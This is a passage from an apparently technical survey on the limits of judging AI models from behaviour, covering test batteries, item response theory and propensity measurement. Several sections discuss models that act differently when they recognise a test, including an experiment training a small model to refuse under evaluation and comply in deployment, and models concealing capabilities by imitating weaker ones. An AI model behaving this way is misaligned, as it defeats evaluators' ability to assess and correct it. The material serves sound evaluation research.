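So P(HH) = P(H) − 0.09, whatever w is. If the bag holds equal numbers of each type, a newly drawn coin has P(H) = 0.5 and P(HH) = 0.41. After one head, these become 0.82 and 0.73. The rank is 2, and "heads" and "tails" can serve as the core tests. The test HH is redundant, and the tester needs to measure only one of the two core probabilities because they add up to 1.

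Suppose the bag might also contain fair coins. A bag of only fair coins also gives P(H) = 0.5, but P(HH) is 0.25 instead of 0.41. Mixtures of the three types can give any value in between. A tester who still used the two-type formula would predict 0.41 and could be wrong by 16 percentage points. Running the supposedly redundant test HH would reveal the mistake.

Adding HH to the core tests fixes the description, because with three types of coin, P(H) and P(HH) determine the probabilities of all other results. For example, P(HHH) = 1.5 P(HH) − 0.59 P(H) + 0.045. But a fourth type would usually make this formula fail too. If a coin's chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1, no finite set of core tests would be enough.

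The same calculation applies to a model that is candid in some conversations and evasive in others. Suppose it admits each error with probability 0.9 in half of its conversations and 0.1 in the other half. A second model admits each error with probability 0.5 in every conversation. If the evaluator tests one error per conversation, as in the original honesty battery, both models score about 50%. With two errors per conversation, the first model admits both in 41% of conversations and the second in 25%.

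### How long a wrong assumption can survive

A description based on the wrong rank can pass many new tests before it fails. Littman and colleagues describe a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would go past an end. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end and gives a signal only if it was already there.

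If the system starts at the right-hand end, the chance of a signal is 1 if the tester resets it at once, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four. These five results can serve as the core tests. If rₙ is the chance of a signal after n floats, the weights that Singh and colleagues give predict the next result:

r₅ = r₄ + 0.75r₃ − 0.75r₂ − 0.0625r₁ + 0.0625r₀ = 0.3125

The same formula, moved along one step at a time, gives every later result.

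Suppose the row really has six positions. The formula still gives the right answers after five, six, seven and eight floats, because the far end has no effect on the signal until the system has had time to reach it and return. The first error comes after nine floats, when the formula predicts 127/512 and the true chance is 126/512. A tester would need hundreds of thousands of runs to detect this difference. Much longer tests would reveal the error with fewer runs, since the chance eventually settles near 1/5 with five positions and 1/6 with six.

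The number of core tests needed also depends on the kind of formula the tester can use. Singh and colleagues describe a row of k bits that the tester can rotate, with only one bit visible at a time. A tester who predicts with weighted sums needs 2ᵏ core tests, while one who knows the right non-linear formula needs only k + 1. For ten bits, that is 1,024 core tests versus 11.

A language model that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite rank, but that rank could be as large as the number of texts it can read. In *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) say that learning exact predictive state representations can't scale to complex systems, and begin a theory of approximate ones.

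A small rank is easier to defend when engineers know where the variation comes from. If a product sends each conversation to one of two models, and each model admits its errors at its own fixed rate, the product behaves like the bag with two types of coin. The comparison fails if the rates also depend on the topic or on how the user asks.

### Machines with limited storage

A machine could also pass a finite battery by storing the answers. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines every conversation that people could type in an hour or less, an enormous but finite number. A team of programmers selects all those in which one side's replies are sensible and records them on tape. Each time the user types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

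This machine would reply sensibly for an hour, whatever the user typed. Block says it still has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies. The programmers could in principle record longer conversations for a longer test.

The machine is also a problem for prediction. Any finite battery has a longest conversation, so a machine whose tape covers that length can pass every test in the battery and still have no reply to print in a longer conversation.

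Nobody could build the tape, however. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* calculates that a table covering conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Shieber (2006) replies to Block that passing a conversation test doesn't logically prove intelligence, but can prove it statistically, given weak assumptions about which machines could really exist. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, presents this argument as a way to reconcile philosophers' objections to the test with the strong sense that a machine that really passed would deserve to be called intelligent. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions, with only a tiny chance of error.

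Addition shows how a limit on storage works together with random questions. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers. Suppose a machine can only look up sums and has room for 10²⁰ of them. The chance that it has stored the answer to a randomly chosen sum is about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁹, so a single correct answer is strong evidence that the machine does more than look sums up. But if its builders knew which 50 sums the evaluator would ask, they would need to store only 50 answers.

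Random questions are much less effective at detecting rare exceptions. A short program could add correctly except when the first number has one particular value. It would need almost no storage, and a random sum would reveal the error only about once in 9 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

The limit on storage is the easiest of these assumptions to defend for a language model, because developers know how large the model is. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take two terabytes, far too little to hold Block's tape. A product that can search the web has access to much more than its weights, but the web is also tiny compared with 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.

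Dispositions such as honesty are hard to test with random questions. Evaluators can use a computer to generate new sums and check the answers, but they can't draw at random from all the situations in which a model might have to admit an error. They draw instead from situations that someone has thought to write down. If they build 50 honesty conversations from ten scenarios and reuse them, a model could pass by learning suitable replies to those ten scenarios, which would take up almost none of its storage.

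## Theory: what behaviour alone leaves undecided

Complete test batteries require assuming limits that are rarely defensible for a language model. Other theorists start from the kind of evidence available and work out which conclusions it would leave undecided, even if an evaluator could collect an unlimited amount of it.

### Predicting a choice in a changed environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that always makes the decision it expects to turn out best. They represent its expectations as a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect rules that gives the probable outcome of each decision. The rules only have to match the AI's behaviour, so nothing inside the AI has to resemble them. An observer watches the AI in one environment and tries to predict its choices after part of that environment changes.

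The AI is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision there. Grounding is a reasonable assumption for an AI trained by trial and error in that environment. The AI is *weakly predictable* after the change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every world model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

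In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. It has correctly learned how often each treatment works and how the results are associated with blood pressure. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that sets blood pressure to a target level, and the observer wants to know which treatment the AI will now choose.

The patients belong to five hidden types of equal size. The table shows whether treatments 0 and 1 work for each type before the second drug, and what two world models predict once everyone takes it.

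| Hidden type | Blood pressure before the second drug | Before: 0 / 1 | World model A: 0 / 1 | World model B: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At target | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | Not at target | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | Not at target | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | At target | works / works | works / works | works / works |
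| 5 | Not at target | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both world models fit everything the observer saw before the second drug, so the AI could be using either. It would choose treatment 1 with A and treatment 0 with B. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at the target, so A and B have to agree about them. The two models differ about how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at the target level, which nobody has seen.

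Bellot and colleagues call the difference in expected success between two decisions the AI's *preference gap*. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is lowest if treatment 1 fails for all three unseen types and treatment 0 works for all three. Treatment 1 then works for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%, a gap of −0.4. The lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.8, because treatment 0 might work for only 20% of patients and treatment 1 for everyone. Since both lower bounds are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observations do raise both bounds, which would be −1 without them.

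The observer can rule out a decision if enough patients were at the target level already. Let z be the target level, let Y = 1 mean that the treatment works, and let P(…; d) be a probability when the AI takes decision d. The AI will not choose d* if, for some other decision d:

P(Z = z, Y = 1; d) + P(Z = z, Y = 0; d*) > 1

Neither term can exceed the share of patients already at the target, which is 40% in the example, so the sum can't exceed 0.8 however well or badly the treatments work. Suppose instead that 90% of patients were already at the target. If 80% of all patients are at the target and recover with treatment 1, and 60% of all patients are at the target and don't recover with treatment 0, the sum is 1.4. Treatment 1 is then better by at least 0.4 even in the worst case for the other 10% of patients, so the AI will not choose treatment 0.

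Theorem 1 in the paper also covers an AI that sees some context c, such as the patient's age, before it chooses. The lowest and highest expected results that the observations allow for a decision d are:

L(d) = E(Y | c, z; d) · P(c, z; d) ÷ [P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d)]

U(d) = [E(Y | c, z; d) · P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d)] ÷ [P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d)]

Here E(Y | c, z; d) is the average result of decision d in cases with context c where Z already had the value z. A grounded AI is weakly predictable in context c, after a change that fixes Z at z, if and only if L(d) > U(d*) for some pair of decisions d and d*, meaning that d's worst case is better than d*'s best case. If no pair meets this condition, there are two world models that fit the observations but lead to opposite choices.

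The bounds already assume that the observer knows every probability exactly, so more observations from the same environment can't improve them, but observations from a different environment can. For instance, if the change will fix both blood pressure and diet, watching the AI where only one of them is fixed may help, provided the AI is grounded there too. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that *something* about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data.

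Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be determined from its behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. Suppose an AI's decisions about one group of people have an average result of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI regards these decisions as fair, in the sense used here, if it expects that the same people would also have averaged 0.7 had they belonged to another group. The observations leave open whether that expected average is 0, 1 or anything in between, so its difference from 0.7 could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. Whatever the observed average, this range includes zero and is one unit wide, so an observer can never prove from behaviour that the AI regards its decisions as unfair, or that it regards them as nearly fair.

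The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the AI maximises its expected result exactly and that the observer knows which result that is. Bellot and colleagues show how the bounds loosen when these assumptions are only roughly true. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions), the two lower bounds in the medical example fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumption about how the two notions relate, both bounds return to −1.

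The formulas also don't use how often the AI made each decision. They use only what happened afterwards, and they rely on the assumption of grounding to draw conclusions about the AI from these facts about its environment. An evaluator who doubts that a language model has learned its environment correctly therefore can't apply them. Bellot and colleagues add that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. This would include many conversations, since each reply affects what the user writes next.

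### Hypotheses that agree on every test

Evaluators often want a much broader conclusion than which treatment an AI will pick. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows its intended norms in every situation. A hypothesis about the model, written θ, specifies how it would respond to every possible interaction. The theorem has three assumptions:

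- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's responses may depend on a cue that is correlated with being tested.
- Two hypotheses, θ and θ′, give the same response probabilities in every tested interaction and different ones elsewhere.

The proof starts from the probability of a test transcript, which is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and those of the model's replies (averaged over the cue, if it varies). These probabilities are the same under θ and θ′, so every possible set of test results has the same probability under both. Therefore, no method of scoring the results can distinguish the two hypotheses.

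The third assumption contains nearly the whole conclusion. The proof does not depend on the cue, and it still holds if the model cannot recognise a test. It therefore shows only ordinary underdetermination, in which a finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis. The turnstile that worked for only one paying customer was an example, and it did not recognise the tester. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs of hypotheses exist simply because testing is finite.

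A model's ability to recognise tests undermines random sampling. An evaluator can draw 500 conversations at random from real use and run them as tests. If the model passes them all and can't distinguish tests from real use, the earlier upper limit of about 0.6% applies to its failure rate in real use. If it can recognise the tests, the same request is a different input in a test than in real use, so the limit applies only to conversations that look like tests. Running another 5,000 of those would not extend the limit to any others.

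Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated robot that must cross a lava field by a bridge. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails. One version of the robot always takes the safe path, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the two versions failed at almost the same rate, 0.009% and 0.008%. In simulated use, where the bridge had guardrails only half the time, the safe version failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

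But an evaluator who removed the guardrails from a few test layouts would almost certainly have caught the second robot. The simulation therefore illustrates a narrow test battery as much as it illustrates recognition. With a language model, the evaluator usually doesn't know which cue to remove.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much recognition can matter. Let I be the amount of information, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), that everything the model observes carries about whether it is being tested. If tests and real use are equally common, and V is the largest difference between them in the probability of any behaviour, then:

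V ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the model's only cue lets it guess its setting correctly 60% of the time, whichever setting it is in. Then I is about 0.02, and the probability of any behaviour can differ between the settings by at most about 20 percentage points. To limit the difference to one point, the cue must let the model guess correctly no more than about 50.5% of the time.

This standard is hard to meet because "everything the model observes" includes the requests themselves. A set of unusual requests fails it even if the model never treats them as tests. The bound is a reason to make tests resemble real use in every respect, but it can't support conclusions from tests that differ from real use.

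### A floor without a ceiling

The evaluator, usually a person or another AI model, can also miss things when deciding whether a response passes. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out what follows when both the evaluator and the model under test can make only certain distinctions.

Two inputs are in the same *cell* for an agent if the agent can't tell them apart, and an agent's cells together form its *partition*. One agent is *at least as sharp* as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. The theory's central assumption is that an agent gives the same reply to any two inputs in the same cell. An evaluator can *grade* a test if any two inputs the evaluator can't tell apart have the same acceptable replies.

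If the examinee can't tell apart two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to give both the same reply. When no reply is acceptable for both, it fails at least one of them, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. If the examinee can draw every distinction the evaluator can, it can ignore any others and reply exactly as an agent that draws only the evaluator's distinctions would. Its replies then don't show what else it can tell apart.

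Mahran combines these two facts in the *echo test*. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it can't tell apart from that input. If every one of the evaluator's cells contains at least one possible reply, an examinee can pass for all inputs if and only if it is at least as sharp as the evaluator. Mahran also proves that no other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about which distinctions the examinee makes. A full pass therefore shows that the examinee makes at least the evaluator's distinctions, but doesn't rule out that it makes many more.

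Mahran's worked example has 20 inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, so the inputs fall into 10 cells, each containing two solutions that the judge can't tell apart. One examinee reads both the answer and the reasoning, and another reads only the answer. Both reply to every input with a valid solution that has the same final answer as the input. They pass all 20 tests with identical replies, so the judge can't tell which one reads the reasoning. A third examinee misreads every 8 as a 3. It gives the same reply to a valid solution ending in 3 and a valid solution ending in 8, so it fails one of those two tests.

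A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because the model may lack the distinction being tested or may not have been trying to pass. If an evaluator tried every input and treated failures on the echo test as evidence of concealment, they would flag every model that honestly lacked one of the evaluator's distinctions and miss a capable model that was replying as the evaluator's equal.

Mahran's results show that adding tests with the same judge can raise the floor only until the tests cover every pair of inputs the judge can tell apart. After that, harder questions or more persistent prompting don't change it. A second judge helps if and only if it can tell apart some pair that the existing judges can't. Running the same judge again may average out random errors in its verdicts, but it doesn't let the judge tell apart any more pairs.

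In the example, adding a second judge that reads only the reasoning would let the two judges together tell all 20 inputs apart. An examinee that can read the reasoning could then prove this by replying accordingly. But if it kept replying with valid solutions only, it would fail all 10 flawed inputs, just as an examinee that can't read the reasoning would. The evaluator therefore still couldn't tell whether a failure came from inability or concealment.

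If a model reproduces a weaker model's behaviour exactly, no judge can tell the two apart from behaviour alone. A sharper judge helps only if the imitation is imperfect, and only on inputs where it notices that the reply differs from the weaker model's. Independent evidence can also help, such as a system log that the model can't alter. If evaluators check several sources against one another, a model that controls just one of them can mislead only about distinctions that none of the others records.

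Behaviour sets a lower bound on the distinctions a system can make, but no upper bound. For language models, the lower bound is less informative than the lack of an upper one. A system that can copy its input passes the echo test on everything, because copying requires it to treat every input differently, but copying a proof doesn't show that it can check one. Mahran accepts this and limits the result to distinctions, which are necessary for a capability but not sufficient. The lack of an upper bound directly affects claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to Mahran, supporting such a claim with behaviour alone requires assuming that the model was cooperating.

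### Which assumptions have support

The same reasoning applies to any science. A physicist who has measured the resistance of a hundred pieces of copper can't prove that the next piece will behave the same way, and Santos-Grueiro notes that philosophers of science have long made this kind of point. Physicists don't conclude from this that the resistance of copper is unknowable. Pointing to an untested alternative that fits the data is therefore a weak objection by itself. It is more useful to ask which assumptions connect the tested cases to the untested ones, and what evidence supports them.

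For copper, that support is strong. Physicists have a well-tested theory of why metals conduct, and copper doesn't behave differently when measured. Both kinds of support are weaker for a language model. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training produces honesty. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test would also score the same as an honest model on every test it recognises, so those scores can't distinguish the two. Evaluators can at least measure how often models recognise tests, and a later section covers the results.

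In an experiment by Santos-Grueiro, about 1,500 training examples were enough to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, output "refuse" when its system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment, without error on new requests. Santos-Grueiro uses this result to answer a possible objection, that training tends to favour simple solutions and the honest model is simpler because it doesn't need a rule for switching.

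This shows that a model can easily learn to switch, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce a switch, because these examples required one. The switch also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Across 2,880 combinations of requests and reworded prompts, half of them meant to indicate evaluation, the model produced a valid label in only 960 cases, and 959 of those were "refuse".

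The theorems also idealise the model and the evaluator, so their conclusions can be too strong or too weak for real evaluations. Mahran's floor assumes that the evaluator tries every input. If there are 10,000 inputs and the examinee confuses just one pair of them, an evaluator who tries 100 at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying both. A pass on a real battery of tests therefore sets a much lower floor than the theorem does.

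Assuming unlimited computation makes concealment look easier than it is. Mahran proves that some way of replying would imitate a weaker model exactly, but a real model would need information about the weaker model's mistakes and the ability to reproduce them on every question. An evaluator could therefore defend the claim that a model lacks an ability by arguing that it couldn't carry out this imitation. That argument needs evidence beyond the pass or fail results.

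Assuming perfect optimality makes prediction look easier than it is, because an AI that sometimes takes the second-best decision may take one that Bellot and colleagues' bounds rule out. They allow for this by requiring the lower bound on the preference gap to exceed a margin. In the case where 90% of patients were already at the target, this lower bound was 0.4. The observer could still rule out treatment 0 for an AI that reliably takes the better decision when the gap exceeds 0.3, but not for one that does so only when the gap exceeds 0.5.

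Mahran's basic theory also requires that the examinee always give the same reply to the same input and remember nothing between tests. Repeating the tests can compensate for random replies. An examinee that can't tell two inputs apart has at most a one in four chance of passing the echo test on both, so if the evaluator runs each input five times, the chance of passing every run is at most 1 in 1,024. Memory is a harder problem because a model that remembers earlier tests may treat the fifth run differently from the first. Mahran's results don't cover that case.

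Researchers can also look inside the model, as Santos-Grueiro recommends. Two models that reply identically in every test may still carry out different internal computations. Mahran's reasoning implies that this internal evidence is limited too. If an instrument gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but identical readings may mean either that the model treats the inputs alike or that the instrument missed the difference.

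## Statistical models that estimate a trait from scored tests

Many hypotheses about an AI model can fit the same test results. Evaluators can narrow the choice with a statistical model in which one or a few unobserved numbers, called *latent traits*, account for how the AI model responds to a whole class of tests. They estimate these numbers from the scores. This is a strong assumption, but evaluators can check it because it implies what should happen when they add tests.

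### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from psychological and educational testing, where examiners wanted to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a test taker passes an item (a single scored test):

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test taker's trait level. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the trait level at which a test taker passes half the time. Its *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply the probability of passing rises around that point. On an item with b = 1 and a = 1, test takers at trait levels 0, 1 and 2 pass with probabilities of 27%, 50% and 73%. If a is 3, the probabilities are 5%, 50% and 95%, so the item separates the three test takers much better.

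An evaluator who knows the difficulty and discrimination of each item can estimate θ by *maximum likelihood*. For each possible θ, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the observed results, and picks the θ with the largest product. Suppose three items have a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a model passes the first two and fails the third. The product is 0.27 at θ = 0, peaks at 0.33 at θ = 0.8, and falls to 0.23 at θ = 2, so the estimate is 0.8.

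If all items have the same discrimination, the formula becomes the *Rasch model*. Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove in *AI Measurement Science* that the total score then contains all the information about θ. In the example, a model gets an estimate of 0.8 whichever two of the three items it passes. With unequal discriminations, the estimate also depends on which items the model passes. If two items have difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5, a model that passes only the first gets an estimate of 0.86, and a model that passes only the second gets −0.86. Truong and Koyejo therefore recommend checking whether the Rasch model fits before trusting a benchmark's percentage of correct answers.

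Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the trait level θ for a model that passes every item, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases. A perfect score shows only that the model's trait level is high compared with the difficulty of the items. The evaluator needs harder items to find out how high it is.

A language model with its randomness switched off always gives the same answer to the same question, so a pass probability of 70% can only describe how often it passes different items of that difficulty. For a person, the probability can also reflect that they may answer the same question differently on another day.

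### What new items should do to the estimate

If the statistical model fits, any set of items whose difficulties the evaluator knows should give the same estimate of the trait level θ, apart from sampling error, even when the raw scores are very different. Suppose an AI model gets 44 of 50 easy sums right (difficulty b = −1) and 13 of 50 hard ones (b = 2). The scores are 88% and 26%, but the estimates of θ are 0.99 and 0.95, with standard errors of about 0.4 and 0.3, so the result from the hard sums agrees with the result from the easy ones.

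If the model had solved 30 of the 50 hard sums, the second estimate would be 2.4, which is 2.7 standard errors above the first. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, so a single ability can't explain the results on both sets. The hard sums may have appeared in the model's training data, or they may require a skill that the easy ones don't.

Evaluators can look for the same problem in the scores of many models. Truong and Koyejo describe a test by Erling Andersen that splits test takers into high and low scorers and estimates the difficulty of each question separately for each group. Under the Rasch model, the two sets of difficulties should agree. A question that is relatively easy for high scorers but relatively hard for low scorers doesn't fit the model.

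Statisticians disagree about what to do with an item that fits the Rasch model badly. Followers of Georg Rasch would remove it because it doesn't measure the same thing as the other items. Other statisticians would keep it and use a more flexible formula. Removal is risky in safety evaluations. If most items test whether an AI model admits its errors, the few that test whether it stands by a correct answer may well fit badly. An evaluator who removed those few would get a more stable estimate of the trait, but would lose the tests that expose a habit of apologising even when the AI model is right.

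### What a good fit leaves open

Difficulties estimated only from passes and failures are circular, as noted earlier, and Voudouris and colleagues object that they also explain very little. Two items with the same difficulty may require entirely different skills, and knowing an item's difficulty doesn't help in writing another that is equally hard. The trait level has the same weakness, since it is whatever value best fits the scores and need not correspond to anything that causes the behaviour.

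The Rasch model can fit the scores perfectly even when the trait is mislabelled. Suppose test items about admitting errors are labelled a measure of "honesty" but actually pick up how readily AI models apologise. New items of the same kind could confirm every estimate, and the label would still be wrong. The correlations between items may also have no common cause. Truong and Koyejo describe network models, in which skills affect one another directly, and note that researchers often can't tell from the data whether a network or a latent trait produced the correlations.

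Voudouris and colleagues also object that the estimates depend on which systems evaluators include. When evaluators add stronger systems or drop weaker ones, the estimates shift, although no system's disposition has changed. Under the Rasch model, however, any sample of test takers should give the same item difficulties. Both claims can be true because analysts have to choose a zero for the scale. If they set it at the average of the systems tested, adding stronger systems lowers the estimates for all the others. The gaps between systems stay the same if the model fits, but they can change if it doesn't. The problem is worse for AI models because evaluators often have only a few to test, and many of them behave alike.

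These limits don't apply to every use of item response theory. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of memory research, where psychologists can predict from theory which tasks will be harder. A list is harder to remember when the distractions between its items are the same items in a different order. Psychologists can therefore explain the difficulty without relying on who failed. For AI, Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring each test item's features independently of how models perform on it, as described earlier.

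### Traits with a best range

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* applies this remedy to propensities, using the curve with two limits mentioned earlier. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless agent takes the long shot, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. If l and u are an item's lower and upper limits, and the band is the range between them, the probability of success is:

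P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) ÷ σ(a′r)²

The first factor falls when the trait level is below the band, and the second falls when it is above. Here r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The probability is close to one half at either limit. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model for capabilities.

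In the money example, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion. With a = 1, an agent at −1 always chooses the best option. The probability of choosing it is 90% for an agent at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

The limits come from a rubric that describes seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3, with examples. Using the rubric, the language model GPT-4.1 starts at level 0 of an item and predicts whether an agent at each successive level would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time, stopping when it predicts that the agent would not. One item offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 gave it a band from −1 to +3, because only someone with a fairly strong taste for risk would gamble $500 for an extra $15.

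The evaluator then runs the items and finds the θ that best fits the successes and failures, again by maximum likelihood. In a simulation with 1,000 items and a true trait level of −1.5, the estimate was −1.51. This shows the calculation works when the formula and the limits are correct.

### Twelve models and four propensities

The band model paper tested twelve language models on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion versus extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Each item set has about 250 questions according to the main text, but 348 to 359 according to the appendix. The questions were easy so that a failure would normally reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability.

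Each model answered with no system prompt and then with seven different ones, which told it to adopt a level from −3 to +3. The researchers calculated the correlation between the level in the prompt and the level they measured. It was 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but the successes were unevenly spread:

| Propensity | Models with a correlation of 0.9 or higher | Lowest correlation |
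|---|---|---|
| Red versus blue | 12 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Risk aversion | 11 of 12 | 0.41 |
| Introversion | 4 of 12 | 0.12 |
| Ultracrepidarianism | 10 of 12 | 0.72 |

The paper interprets some of the low correlations as resistance to the prompts, but the estimates for each level suggest that the measurement may have failed in some cases. GPT-4o's correlation for introversion is only 0.60 because of one point. When the prompt called for extreme introversion, the estimate was 1.44, on the extraverted side, with a standard error of 1.96. That estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, and the correlation would be 0.99 without it. The paper makes a similar allowance for imprecision with another model, o1, whose estimate at one level of ultracrepidarianism was −13.68 with a standard error of 393.

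The lowest correlation, 0.12, belongs to a Nemotron model. When it was told to be extremely introverted, its estimated trait level was 2.74, near the extraverted end, with a standard error of only 0.14. This may be because the formula uses only whether the model succeeded on each item. In one item, for example, the best choice is a yellow car and the alternatives are red and blue, so an agent obsessed with red and an agent obsessed with blue would both fail. A model that fails nearly every item could therefore have a trait level far below the bands or far above them, and the calculation may place it on the wrong side. Recording which wrong option the model chose would help distinguish these cases.

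The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise together, not whether they match. Llama 3.2 has a correlation of 0.95 for ultracrepidarianism, yet as the prompted level rose from −3 to +3, its measured level rose only from −1.64 to −0.18. The prompts also spelled out much of the behaviour that the items test. For example, the prompt for strong risk aversion told the model to prefer the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. High correlations therefore show that the method can detect an instruction to behave in a certain way, but not that it can detect a tendency the model acquired in training.

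The unprompted results are closer to what an evaluator wants, but some of them are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2's estimated risk aversion was −2.79 without a system prompt, which means extreme risk-seeking, and 1.33 with a prompt asking for no preference either way. The weights were the same in both cases, so "Llama 3.2 is risk-seeking" would describe only the model without a system prompt.

### How much the propensities add to prediction

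The same researchers tested whether information about propensities helps predict success on other questions. For each AI model, they trained one statistical predictor on 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, and another on those ratings plus the question's propensity bands. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

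The researchers used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exam questions, and twelve AI models. When the predictors had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the propensity bands raised AUROC by an average of 0.0015, well within chance (p = 0.38). The gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068) when the researchers held out one whole benchmark at a time, with improvements for ten of the twelve models.

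A gain of 0.019 is small. Out of 1,000 pairs of one success and one failure, the better predictor would order about 19 more correctly. The p-value accounts only for variation between the twelve AI models. All twelve were tested on the same six benchmarks, so the result could differ with another six.

The gain is still interesting because it appeared on benchmarks the predictors had not seen, where a description of the questions has to generalise. The width of the bands seems to matter too. When the researchers replaced each band with its midpoint, AUROC on the held-out benchmarks fell by about 0.008, though one of the three ways of rounding the midpoint gave no significant difference. A midpoint of 0 could mean that the question requires strict neutrality or that the propensity is irrelevant to it, and only the width of the band distinguishes the two.

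However, the predictors used the bands assigned to the questions, not the trait levels estimated for the AI models. The experiment supports the idea that propensity ratings describe something relevant about a question. It doesn't test whether a model with an estimated risk aversion of 2 on one battery will behave consistently with that level on the next, which is the prediction a trait level is supposed to support. Questionnaire and agent studies, covered later, come closer to testing that.

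### The battery of October 2026

The October 2026 battery by Romero and colleagues extends the method from four propensities to 28, in five groups: survival (such as risk aversion), needs (such as the need for power), personality, influence over others (such as Machiavellianism), and values. Experts wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o wrote the items. The items cover ten contexts for each propensity, many of them high-risk, such as financial advice and cybersecurity.

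Every item offers three options: one that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. Each item is meant to separate two neighbouring levels. For example, an item meant to separate +1 from +2 should have a band from −3 to +1.

The only validation so far is the comparison described earlier, between the intended bands and a second language model's ratings. Exact agreement was 59.7% for items with bands from −2 to +3, but only 7.7% for items with bands from 0 to +3. It also varied by propensity, from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. For universalism and benevolence, the rated band was on average more than one level away from the intended one.

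These errors could be hard to notice later. If the rater placed every limit for one propensity a level too high, every AI model's estimate would be a level too high. The formula would fit just as well, and new items rated the same way would give estimates consistent with the old ones. The centres of the bands moved by only −0.05 on average across the whole battery, but opposite errors in different propensities can cancel out in that average.

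Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's trait level. They say the battery's quality will depend on whether it can explain and predict behaviour. They also leave open whether some pairs, such as the need for power and power as a value, are separate traits in AI systems.

Rubrics therefore resolve part of the objection to trait models. The scale exists before any AI model takes the test, so adding or removing systems can't change a model's result. An item's rating also gives a reason why the item should be hard for an agent with a particular bias. But that reason is a hypothesis by the people who wrote the rubric, applied by a language model. To show that the named feature causes the behaviour, an evaluator has to change that feature and nothing else. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the papers presenting the critique, the band model and the battery, so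 the three papers are not independent.

### Reliability and validity

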